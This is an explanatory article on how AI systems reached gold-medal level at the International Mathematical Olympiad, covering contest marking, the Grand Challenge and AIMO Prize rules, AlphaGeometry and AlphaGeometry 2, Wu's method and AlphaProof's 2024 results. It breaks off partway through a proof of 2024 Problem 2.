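# How AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, from formal proof search to natural-language proofs

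## The Olympiad as a test for machines

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than 100 countries write proofs for six problems. Since about 2019, some AI researchers have treated an IMO gold medal as a target for machine reasoning. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which search for proofs in languages a computer can check, missed gold by one point. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level with proofs in ordinary prose, and in July 2026 systems of both kinds scored full marks. Forecasters had made public bets on when a machine would reach gold. Both the results and the bets depend on how the contest awards points and on rules for machines that a few researchers drafted in 2019.

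### The contest and its marks

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, and seven countries took part. Each country now sends up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university, who compete as individuals. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses but no books or calculators. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory, and none needs calculus. The IMO gives the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day starts with its easiest problem and ends with its hardest. In olympiad slang, "a Problem 6" means a very hard problem.

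Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, which makes 42 a perfect score. Markers award points for proofs. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof gets at most 1 point, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), a preview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Markers give partial credit sparingly in general. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, marked Problem 5 in 2024 and reports in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

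The markers agree on a marking scheme for each problem before they see any students' answers, then settle each student's score in a meeting with that student's team leaders. The schemes are not public, which makes it harder for outsiders to mark a machine's answers. Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that shortlisted the 2024 problems, argued in a forum exchange shortly before the 2025 contest that a proper comparison with human scores needs the same schemes, and therefore the IMO's own markers (Myers and Buzzard, 2025).

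About half the contestants get a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one student in twelve gets gold. The team leaders, who form the Jury, set the medal boundaries after the marking. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 they have voted using charts that show how many medals each option would give but not the scores, to make it harder for leaders to favour their own students. The gold threshold therefore depends on how well that year's students did on that year's paper, and it varies considerably. The figures below come from the IMO's *Results* and, for the latest contest, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

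| Year | Gold threshold | In full solutions and extra points | Full solutions needed without partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 3 × 7 + 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | 34 | 4 × 7 + 6 | 5 |
| 2023 | 32 | 4 × 7 + 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 29 | 4 × 7 + 1 | 5 |
| 2025 | 35 | 5 × 7 | 5 |
| 2026 | 29 | 4 × 7 + 1 | 5 |

Four full solutions make 28 points. When the threshold is 29, a contestant with four needs one more point, perhaps for a useful first step on a problem they did not solve. One of the British students won gold this way in 2026, with marks of 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1. When the threshold is 35, five full solutions are enough. Other combinations are possible, such as three full solutions and eight points of partial credit for a total of 29, but strict marking makes them hard to achieve. A program that either proves a statement or gets nothing must solve five problems to reach any threshold from 29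 to 35.

Because the gold cutoff changes from year to year, the same score can earn different medals. A score of 28 was gold in 2021 and silver in 2024. In 2025 the Jury gave gold to 72 of 630 contestants, well over a twelfth. Forty-five students had tied on 35 points, so a cutoff of 36 would have left only 27 golds. Epoch AI calls medals a fickle metric for machines because the cutoff depends only on which problems were hard for people, and different problems are often hard for machines.

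### Why the benchmark lasted

Researchers compare AI systems on tests called benchmarks, but most benchmarks eventually stop being useful. Sometimes systems can guess the answers. Often the questions end up in the models' training data, and then nobody can tell reasoning from memory. The IMO is fairly well protected against both problems. Guessing helps little because an answer without a proof earns at most one point. The problems must be new and never used in another competition, and everyone who has seen them must keep them secret until the contest is over. Researchers can also compare AI systems with humans, since about 600 well-trained students take the same exam.

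In 2020, Daniel Selsam, then at Microsoft Research, said in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* that Olympiad problems were attractive because they were the hardest that smart people could learn to solve "somewhat reliably". His group was using proof software written by Leonardo de Moura, who guessed that it would probably score zero.

The protection is limited. Each exam is new only once, so a clean test offers just six problems a year, which is a very small sample. Problem authors also borrow ideas from research articles, safely assuming that no teenager has read them, but a language model may well have. Epoch AI gives an example from the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad. Several models identified a connection between one problem and Gabriel graphs, though it didn't lead them to a solution.

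The usual measure of a problem's difficulty is its MOHS rating, which Chen (2025) defines in steps of 5 in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*. A problem rated 5 is very easy by IMO standards. A 25 is well suited to be the middle problem of a day, a 40 is too hard for that position, and a 50 is "brutal", solved by perhaps five contestants. The scale goes up to 60 for problems unsuitable for any exam. Chen rated the six problems of the 2024 IMO, in order, 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40.

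These ratings are one person's judgements, as Chen says at length, at one point calling them "a whole lot of nonsense". They assume a well-trained student who knows the standard techniques, and they count fiddly details as part of the difficulty. Chen also departs from the score statistics where they seem misleading. Problems 2 and 3 of 2017 are both rated 40, although contestants averaged 2.304 points on Problem 2 and 0.042 on Problem 3. Chen thinks the markers were far too generous on Problem 2, and that it took so much time that hardly anyone could make a proper attempt at Problem 3. By January 2024, students' arguments about ratings had become so tiresome that Chen (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, told the more advanced students to stop using the scale.

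People who study AI results still use these difficulty ratings for lack of anything better. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concedes that the ratings are subjective but treats them as the nearest thing to an authoritative opinion. They seem fair for comparing one year's exam with another's, but they are less reliable for predicting what a machine will solve, because they reflect how hard a problem feels to a trained teenager with a pen and a time limit.

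### Proofs in prose and proofs in code

Contestants write natural-language proofs, in ordinary mathematical prose, and a person has to read them. A formal proof is a proof in a programming language, which a computer can check line by line. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. In prose:

> Let m = 2a and n = 2b, where a and b are whole numbers.
> Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even.

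And in Lean, the language that AlphaProof and most later formal systems use:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n a b : ℤ) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by rw [hm, hn]; ring
```

The first line introduces four integers and two assumptions, labeled `hm` and `hn`. The second line states the claim, and the proof follows `by`. In the proof, `rw` replaces m and n with their values, and `ring` confirms identities of school algebra.

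Suppose a student writes "let m = 2a and n = 2a". The conclusion is still true, but the argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal, and a tired marker could miss the error. Lean would reject this as a proof of the theorem above and accept it only for a narrower theorem that includes those assumptions.

De Moura launched Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and its users maintain mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. The checker guarantees that the claim follows from the assumptions, but somebody still has to write the claim and make sure it means the same as the exam problem, which can take real work. The mathematics blog Lemmata gives the example of a 2024 problem about a snail that must cross a grid of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible. A ten-year-old knows what a strategy for the snail would be, but a Lean version needs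 definitions of an attempt, of what the snail has learned so far, and of a strategy as a function from that knowledge to the next attempt. Different translations can also make a problem easier or harder, so *IMO Lean formalization conventions* calls for one common version to avoid the bias that would come from entrants each writing their own.

Problems that ask for an answer have a further loophole. If asked to determine all functions with some property, a program could reply "the set of all functions with that property" and prove it correct in one line. Compfiles, a public catalogue of olympiad problems in Lean, prints the program's answer for a person to look at, so even formal checking involves a brief human review.

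Formal proof is attractive for AI because it suits reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Programs taught themselves chess and Go this way, with the rules of the game determining who won. Lemmata extends the comparison to proofs, treating each new line of Lean as a move and a finished proof that the checker accepts as a win. Unless the checker has a bug, the score is always right, and no person has to grade the proof. However, people have written very little mathematics in formal languages. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says this shortage had held the approach back, and that orders of magnitude more material is available in natural language. Autoformalization, the machine translation of prose into formal language,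 is one way to narrow the gap.

A language model that works in prose can learn from existing mathematical writing, and nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language for it. But it can write a wrong step that looks correct, and its proofs are much harder to score. Epoch AI noted that, as of mid-2025, reinforcement learning for language models relied heavily on problems with short answers, where a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This check can miss a bad argument that ends in the right number. To reward good proofs, a developer needs a judge that can tell them from bad ones, but human experts are slow and other models make mistakes.

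Developers can also improve results after training by using more test-time compute, which is computation used while solving a problem. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before its answer, does this by itself. A scaffold is a program around the model that adds test-time compute by making the model draft, check, revise or choose among several attempts. Epoch AI describes a scaffold in which a model writes 32 solutions and then judges them against each other in a knock-out tournament, which takes 31 comparisons before a single proof goes to the marker. A human contestant can work for at most nine hours, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model in that time, so the same time limit constrains a machine much less.

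### The Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize

In September 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019), a post on the Lean users' forum, announced a project to build an AI that could win gold. Selsam was one of the project's founders. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who later joined the team, admitted in the replies that he had laughed at the idea that April. He now thought a program might solve the occasional problem, but he still considered gold a very lofty ambition.

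The IMO Grand Challenge had strict rules. The AI would receive each problem in Lean and had to return a Lean proof that the checker could process within 10 minutes. There was no partial credit. Like a student, the AI had 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, but it could use any amount of computing power in that time. It could not query the internet. It also had to be open-source, easy to reproduce, and public before the first day of the contest, which ruled out training on the contest problems. The organisers called these rules a preliminary proposal, and the plan stayed fairly loose. In a forum discussion that May, Rute (2021) was still asking whether the challenge was a competition or more of a benchmark for people to publish papers on.

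Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, a thread on the same forum, asked how human judges could say why a machine deserved its medal if its proofs had to be in Lean, although the real contest is in prose. Selsam answered that people should agree on the scoring in advance, and that human judges might make it hard to avoid a controversy after the test. Selsam also worried that some clever procedure might grind its way to gold with proofs that no one could follow, and would probably have called that a quirk of the test rather than progress in AI. The 10-minute limit was meant partly to guard against this.

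The assumption that the first solutions would be formal began to weaken before any system came close to gold. In a January 2023 exchange (Commelin and Rute, 2023), Jason Rute put the probability that they would be formal at 80%, down from 99% before Minerva, a Google language model that worked through mathematics problems in prose. Johan Commelin had drawn the opposite lesson from ChatGPT. It produced such convincing nonsense that he thought only a formally verified proof from a computer would do.

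The next big incentive was for proofs written in prose. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets set up the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund independent of both the IMO and the Grand Challenge. Its announcement, *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, offered $5 million to the first publicly shared model to reach gold standard in a competition approved by the prize's organisers, and up to $5 million for progress along the way. Under the design principles in the firm's *About the Prize*, the model must take problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read, which an expert panel marks by the usual olympiad criteria.

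The AIMO Prize also allows more time for sharing work. Entrants must share theirs by the time they collect the money, whereas the Grand Challenge required the system to be public before the contest began. For the first progress prize, in 2024, XTX Markets specified that entrants had to share their code, methodology, data and model parameters. A company that keeps its model private can meet neither set of rules, however many points it scores. The rules took on practical importance once people could bet on the outcome. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, a real-money market on whether an AI would win gold before 2026, listed both the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets as sources for verifying the result, although the committee had asked for proofs in Lean and XTX Markets for proofs that people could read.

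## AlphaGeometry and its successor

Geometry was the first branch of the contest in which a program came close to medal standard. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, January 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that used its own small formal language instead of Lean. The language can state that points lie on one line or circle, that lines are parallel or perpendicular, that two angles, lengths or ratios are equal, and not much else. Lean can express far more, but formal proofs to train on were even scarcer in geometry than in other subjects. The narrower language allows a program to list everything that follows from a diagram and to generate its own theorems for training.

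### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine, which deduces facts by fixed rules, with a language model, which suggests new points. For example, to prove the textbook theorem that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the engine first applies its rules to the given facts. It runs out of new conclusions without proving the theorem, so the language model suggests adding a point D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then runs again, using the added facts that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal.

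On a harder problem, AlphaGeometry's language model adds a point to the diagram and the symbolic engine tries again to prove the goal. They repeat this until the engine succeeds or the program reaches its limit of 16 rounds. Problem 3 from the 2015 Olympiad required three added points.

The engine applies a list of geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", and does algebra on angles, ratios and distances. For the algebra, it turns each equality into a linear equation by writing an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines and a ratio as a difference of logarithms. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so b = d. Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, finds all such consequences at once. The engine passes results between the rules and the algebra until neither produces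 anything new, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

But the engine cannot add new points to a diagram. Choosing a useful one from the infinitely many possibilities is often the hardest part of an olympiad geometry problem. AlphaGeometry's small language model (151 million parameters) suggests one construction at a time, such as "construct X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The program keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions and runs the engine on them in parallel, using 10,000 processors in the main experiment. A bad suggestion wastes some computing time but cannot lead to a proof of a false statement, because every deduction in the final proof comes from the engine.

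### Training on random diagrams

Trinh and colleagues got round the shortage by generating their own theorems and proofs:

1. A program builds a random diagram, one construction at a time.
2. The engine deduces every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, the program traces the proof backwards and keeps only the premises and steps that the fact needs.
4. The program checks which points the proof uses although the statement of the fact does not need them. It moves their construction out of the problem and into the proof.

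Step 4 teaches the model to add points. In the paper's example, the engine's proof that HA is perpendicular to BC uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to define H, A, B or C. The training example therefore leaves D and E out of the problem, and the model has to learn to add them.

The researchers began with nearly a billion random sets of premises and ran the process on 100,000 processors for 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million included at least one added point. They trained the model on the whole collection and then again on those 9 million. None of the test problems appeared in the data, so memorised solutions cannot explain the results.

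### The average gold medalist

The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022, chosen because the language could express them. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The engine alone solved 14, and 18 when it chose extra points using rules written by human experts. GPT-4, asked to write whole proofs in prose, solved none.

Trinh and colleagues compared this with an "average gold medalist", who scored 25.9. They divided contestants' real scores on each problem by 7, so that 4 points out of 7 counted as 0.57 of a problem solved, then averaged the results over the gold medalists and added up the averages across the problems. The same method gave 22.9 for silver and 19.3 for bronze. The average medalist is a composite of different students in different years, and nobody sat all 30 problems. The students earned partial credit, read the problems in prose and had a time limit, while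 the machine scored 0 or 1 on each problem and started from a translation. Trinh and colleagues call the comparison approximate. It also covers only geometry, and a student can win gold without being especially good at geometry.

The choice of problems mattered more than any of this. When the same research group later tested the system on all the IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry solved 27 of 50 problems, almost the same as an average bronze medalist's score (27.1). It solved only two of the 20 problems missing from the earlier test. Its near-gold result therefore applied only to problems its language could express, which were also easier for people.

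### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

Google DeepMind had an improved version ready for the July 2024 contest. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the changes, starting with the language used to state problems. The new language covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. It can express questions about the size of an angle, sums of angles or lengths, and what happens to one point as another moves. It also allows points that have to satisfy three or more conditions at once. The program can't draw diagrams with such points step by step, so it searches numerically for positions that fit.

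The new engine can handle two names for the same point, whereas the old engine treated differently named points as different. This change makes a common olympiad trick possible. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to start with a point X′ where line a meets the circle, prove that X′ lies on b, and conclude that X′ and X are the same point.

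The engine is also much faster. To find similar triangles, the old version compared combinations of points, and in the worst case the work grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new one goes through the triangles once, records the shape of each, and reports a match when a shape repeats. Chervonyi and colleagues also rewrote the core calculations in C++. On 25 problems that the engine could not finish alone, the average time to exhaust its deductions fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. Since the engine runs again after every suggestion, the speedup allows a far wider search.

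The researchers replaced the language model with several models based on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and trained them on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of the proofs involved added points, up from 9%. The models also received more information before suggesting anything: what the engine had already proved, what it could prove if the goal were true, and what appeared to be true when the program measured the diagram.

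Several searches run in parallel. Some consider many possible constructions but add only a few in sequence, while others consider fewer and add more. When an attempt fails, the program saves any facts it proved about the original diagram in a database that all the searches share. It doesn't save facts about added points, because they would be meaningless in a search without those points.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems (84%), while the original solved 54%. The 50 come from 45 contest problems, some of which the researchers split in two.

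| | 30 problems | 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, engine only | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, engine only | 15 | 16 |
| Average bronze medalist | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Average silver medalist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, one search | 28 | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 30 | 42 |

The full system beat the average gold medalist by about one problem, and it needed the combined searches to do so. The problems were old, and the researchers had used them to compare settings such as the width and depth of the search, so the score may partly reflect tuning to this set. For a harder test, they took problems from the difficult end of the IMO shortlists, the lists of candidates from which each year's paper is chosen, and left out any that had appeared in the contest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of these 30 problems.

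### Problem 4 of 2024

Problem 4 of the 2024 contest starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. Its incentre I is the centre of the incircle, the circle that touches all three sides. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and the line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle. The task is to prove that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

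Midpoints and incentres go badly together. The angles of triangle ABC do not lead in any simple way to angle KIL, and contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point E, on the line BI, with angle AEB = 90°. The half of the argument that involves L then goes like this:

1. Because AEB is a right angle, E lies on the circle with diameter AB. The centre of that circle is L, so LA = LE, and angle ALE is twice angle ABE, which makes it equal to the angle of the triangle at B.
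2. P is equally far from I and C, and angle IPC also equals the angle at B. Triangles ALE and IPC are therefore similar, and AL/CP = AE/CI.
3. Triangles AEI and CIX both have a right angle, at E and at I, and their angles at A and C are equal. They are similar too, so AE/CI = AI/CX.
4. Together these give AL/CP = AI/CX. Angles LAI and PCX are both half the triangle's angle at A, so triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and angle AIL equals angle CXP.

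More work with ratios shows that triangles AKI and BPY are similar, so angle AIK equals angle BYP. Angle KIL is the sum of angles AIL and AIK, so it equals the sum of the angles at X and Y in triangle XPY. The third angle of that triangle is YPX, so angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

Google DeepMind reports that the program found its proof within 19 seconds of receiving the problem, which people had translated into formal language. Joseph Myers gave the proof the full seven points, which counted towards the 28 that AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof scored together. Chervonyi and colleagues offer the proof as an example of superhuman creativity. The point E is neat, but by Chen's ratings this was the second easiest of the six problems.

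### How much did the language model add?

An older approach to geometry uses coordinates and needs no extra points. For the triangle with AB = AC, B can be at (−1, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC then becomes (x + 1)² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to x = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/(1 + x) = y/(1 − x), which holds when x = 0. Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, does this systematically for statements that can be written as polynomial equations. It eliminates variables to determine whether the conclusion follows. In principle it can decide all 30 test problems, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

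Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with solving 10 of the 30 problems, allowing up to 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues retested it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (April 2024) and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the problems. On an ordinary laptop, the method solved 14 of them within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of these 15, so the two methods together solved 27 of 30, more than the average gold medalist. Wu's method combined with only AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, without a language model, solved 21. Siddharth Bhat, a co-author, compared IMO geometry to a chess endgame, with "little wiggle room".

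Sinha and colleagues credit classical methods with all 21 solved problems, which is a bit generous. The engine's geometric rules were old and solved 7 problems on their own, but the AlphaGeometry paper introduced the algebra that doubled this to 14. Still, their result shows that a laptop could solve much of the benchmark without a neural network.

Trinh and colleagues had already explained that they preferred step-by-step search to Wu's algebraic method because Wu's method does not produce a proof that people can read. They also considered search closer to human reasoning and more useful outside geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues later added that the score of 27 out of 30 covered only a subset of IMO geometry. Their own system solved all 30 problems, and 42 of the wider set of 50. This is good evidence against the claim that algebra had caught up, but geometry is still a narrow domain.

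In December 2025, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) posed a more awkward challenge by keeping the loop but removing the language model. Its engine, about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, solved 25 of the 30 problems when given random extra points. The full program, HAGeo, prioritizes points where something coincides, such as where three lines cross or a midpoint happens to fall on a circle, and it solved 28. It also solved the 2024 problem in less than 20 seconds on ordinary processors.

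With a fast enough engine, random points do about as well on those 30 problems as AlphaGeometry's language model, which had raised the score from 14 to 25. That increase is therefore weaker evidence that the model had learned where to put points. The set may also be too easy to show a difference between the methods. On 409 olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty, HAGeo solved 64%, random points 50% and AlphaGeometry 43%, though AlphaGeometry ran with a much smaller search than in its original tests. Of the 43 problems in the second-hardest group, HAGeo solved five and the other two methods solved two each.

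None of this shows how much the Gemini-based models contribute to AlphaGeometry 2, whose engine is also fast, and the published comparison doesn't include a version of that engine with random points. Learning does seem to help on the larger set. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a general language model trained to use a geometry engine solved 44 of the same 50 problems after only 13,000 training examples.

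Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 1 of the 2020 Olympiad. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming error and count 24 solved problems instead of 25.

### What the system could not do

The geometry engine could not handle algebra, number theory or combinatorics. Most IMO exams have one or two geometry problems, so even a perfect geometry solver would usually score only 7 or 14 points out of 42. AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems from 2000 and 2015, and the American team's coach recommended full marks for its proofs. Those 14 points would have earned a medal in either year, but were far below the score needed for gold. Trinh and colleagues thought their approach could work in other branches of mathematics, given a formal language, a way to generate random premises and an engine that can trace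 its own deductions. They said that even the formal definitions for combinatorics were at an early stage.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the AlphaProof paper, explains that many contest geometry questions were impractical even to state in Lean because its library had gaps in subjects such as incircles and congruence. For the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind therefore used AlphaGeometry 2 for plane geometry and AlphaProof for the rest.

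AlphaGeometry 2 missed eight problems. Its language cannot express six of them, which involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points. It attempted the other two, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, and failed. People solve these with advanced techniques such as inversion, which can turn lines into circles and circles into lines, but the engine has no rules for such techniques. In theory, the system could still find longer proofs by adding more points to the diagram.

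Translating problems into the system's formal language was another weakness. Chervonyi and colleagues asked Gemini to translate each problem five times and then combine the attempts. This correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express, with hardly any errors on the easier ones. At the 2025 IMO, however, the automated version read the geometry problem, Problem 2, from prose and solved it in 20 seconds. Other researchers could not easily build on the system because the models and the full search depend on Google's internal infrastructure. In August 2026, Li, Bi and colleagues complained in *Euclid-Omni* that no group with an IMO-level geometry system had yet released its training data or the program that generated it.

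## AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind used AlphaProof for the five non-geometry problems on the 2024 paper, which were worth 35 of the 42 points. AlphaProof had learned to write Lean proofs mainly by trial and error. It solved three of the five, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. Google DeepMind announced the result in July 2024 and published the method in Nature in November 2025.

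### Eighty million statements

AlphaProof takes its learning method from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Self-play gave AlphaZero as many training games as it needed. A theorem prover has no opponent, so it needs a supply of statements to prove, and people had written very few of them in Lean.

Google DeepMind began with about a million problems in prose and trained a version of Gemini to translate them into formal statements. The model translated each problem in many ways, according to Jason Rute's summary of a talk by DeepMind's David Silver, posted in the Lean users' forum thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the total as 80 million statements, or about 80 per problem.

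Some of these translations are bound to be wrong, but a wrong one can still serve for training. Suppose the prose says that taking b away from a and adding it back gives a, and the translator picks the wrong kind of number:

```lean
theorem add_back (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
```

Natural numbers (ℕ) have no negatives, so Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0 in ℕ. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3, so the statement is false. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checks disproofs just as strictly, so the system can learn from this statement by finding the counterexample. If the translator drops a condition or changes a number, the result is a different problem, and perhaps not a sensible one, but any proof that Lean accepts is still a valid proof of the altered statement.

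In the contest itself, a proof of the wrong statement is worthless. People therefore translated the six problems by hand.

### How the search works

As someone writes a proof, Lean keeps track of what remains to be proved, called the goal state. A command that changes the goal state is called a tactic. In the earlier proof about even numbers, the goal starts as m + n = 2(a + b). The tactic `rw [hm, hn]` turns it into 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which `ring` then proves. According to Rute's summary, AlphaProof treats the goal state as the position on a game board and the tactic as a move.

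A language model proposes tactics, and a tree search in the style of AlphaZero decides which to pursue. From each goal state, the search runs several proposed tactics in Lean to see what each leads to, then puts more effort into the branches that look likely to end in a proof. If Lean rejects a tactic, that branch ends. Some tactics split one goal into several, and the search has to prove them all. Induction, for instance, leaves a starting case and a step from each case to the next.

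A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but Lean accepts an unlimited number of tactics, because many of them take a formula as an argument and the formula can be anything. Rute explained that the simplest remedy in earlier systems was to consider only the model's top few suggestions. With this approach, more searching will not help if the model never suggests the formula that a proof depends on.

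AlphaProof trains on every proof that Lean accepts, so it can then solve slightly harder problems. Google DeepMind ran this loop over millions of problems in the weeks before the contest.

Stanislas Polu wondered whether the reference to AlphaZero was just marketing. He had tried the same kind of search on proofs and never convinced himself that it beat the simpler method of sampling whole proofs, keeping the ones that work, and retraining on them. Rute replied that an earlier system from Meta had learned much faster with tree search than with the simpler method, though he allowed that something better than either might exist. Rute also thought that the main pipeline was fairly standard and that a large team with a great deal of computing power had made it work.

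### Training during the contest

Learning from finished proofs doesn't work on a problem that is far too hard, because every attempt fails and there is no success to reinforce. AlphaProof therefore generated variations of the contest problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and kept training on the results while the contest problem remained unsolved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* calls this method test-time reinforcement learning and puts the number of variants in the millions.

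For example, Problem 2 was to find all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. A variant might add the assumption that a = b. The two numbers are then the same, so their greatest common divisor is aⁿ + a, which stops changing only when a = 1. This variant is far easier than the original, but solving it gives the model some practice with the same kind of expression.

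A student who is stuck may also try a special case in the hope that it will suggest something, but AlphaProof changes its own network as it works, so the model that finally solves a problem is specialized for that problem. This uses a lot of test-time compute, which is probably a large part of why some of the solutions took days.

### Where the answers came from

Four of the six problems require an answer as well as a proof. Lean can check that an answer is right, but a person or program has to propose it first.

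Google DeepMind used the already public Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate hundreds of candidate answers. The model had access to Python and some worked examples, according to a passage from the Nature article that a reader quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the results, explained that the system then ruled out many candidates by finding easy counterexamples.

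Problem 1 shows how wrong answers can be ruled out before a full proof is worth attempting. It asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is divisible by n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer "all integers" fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not divisible by 2. "All multiples of 4" fails because it leaves out α = 2, for which the sum is n(n + 1) and always divisible by n. The correct answer, the even integers, passes any such test.

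The Lean theorems Google DeepMind published already have the answers filled in, which made some readers suspicious. Heather Macbeth, a Lean expert, asked in Wieser's thread whether the system had found the answers itself. Kevin Buzzard confirmed that it had, and said he would otherwise have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems, but AlphaProof could not prove the answer to Problem 5.

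### Twenty-eight points

The United Kingdom hosted the 2024 contest in Bath, where 609 students from 108 countries competed, according to Bajnok, Berman and Treviño. The table lists the machine results alongside Chen's difficulty ratings.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof | 7 |
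| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof | 7 |

The total of 28 was a silver-medal score, one point below the gold threshold that 58 students reached. Gowers, a Fields medalist and former IMO gold medalist, marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, who had won two IMO golds as a student. Google DeepMind also tried the same problems on a Gemini-based system that worked in prose, but published no score for it.

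AlphaProof needed one more point for gold. Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, reports from a 2025 lecture by Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's leaders, that the team thought the system might be close to an intermediate result on Problem 3 worth one point. They let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress.

### Problem 2 and the number ab + 1

The answer to Problem 2 is that only a = b = 1 works. All the difficulty lies in thinking of the number M = ab + 1, which the question does not mention. Here is a slightly shortened form of the proof by Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*:

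1. Neither a nor b shares a factor with M, since such a factor would have to divide 1. By a standard theorem of Euler's, there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1 on division by M.
2. For such an n, multiply aⁿ⁻¹ + b by a. The result is aⁿ + ab, which leaves remainder 1 + (−1) = 0. So M divides aⁿ⁻¹ + b, and by the same argument it divides bⁿ⁻¹ + a. It therefore divides their greatest common divisor.
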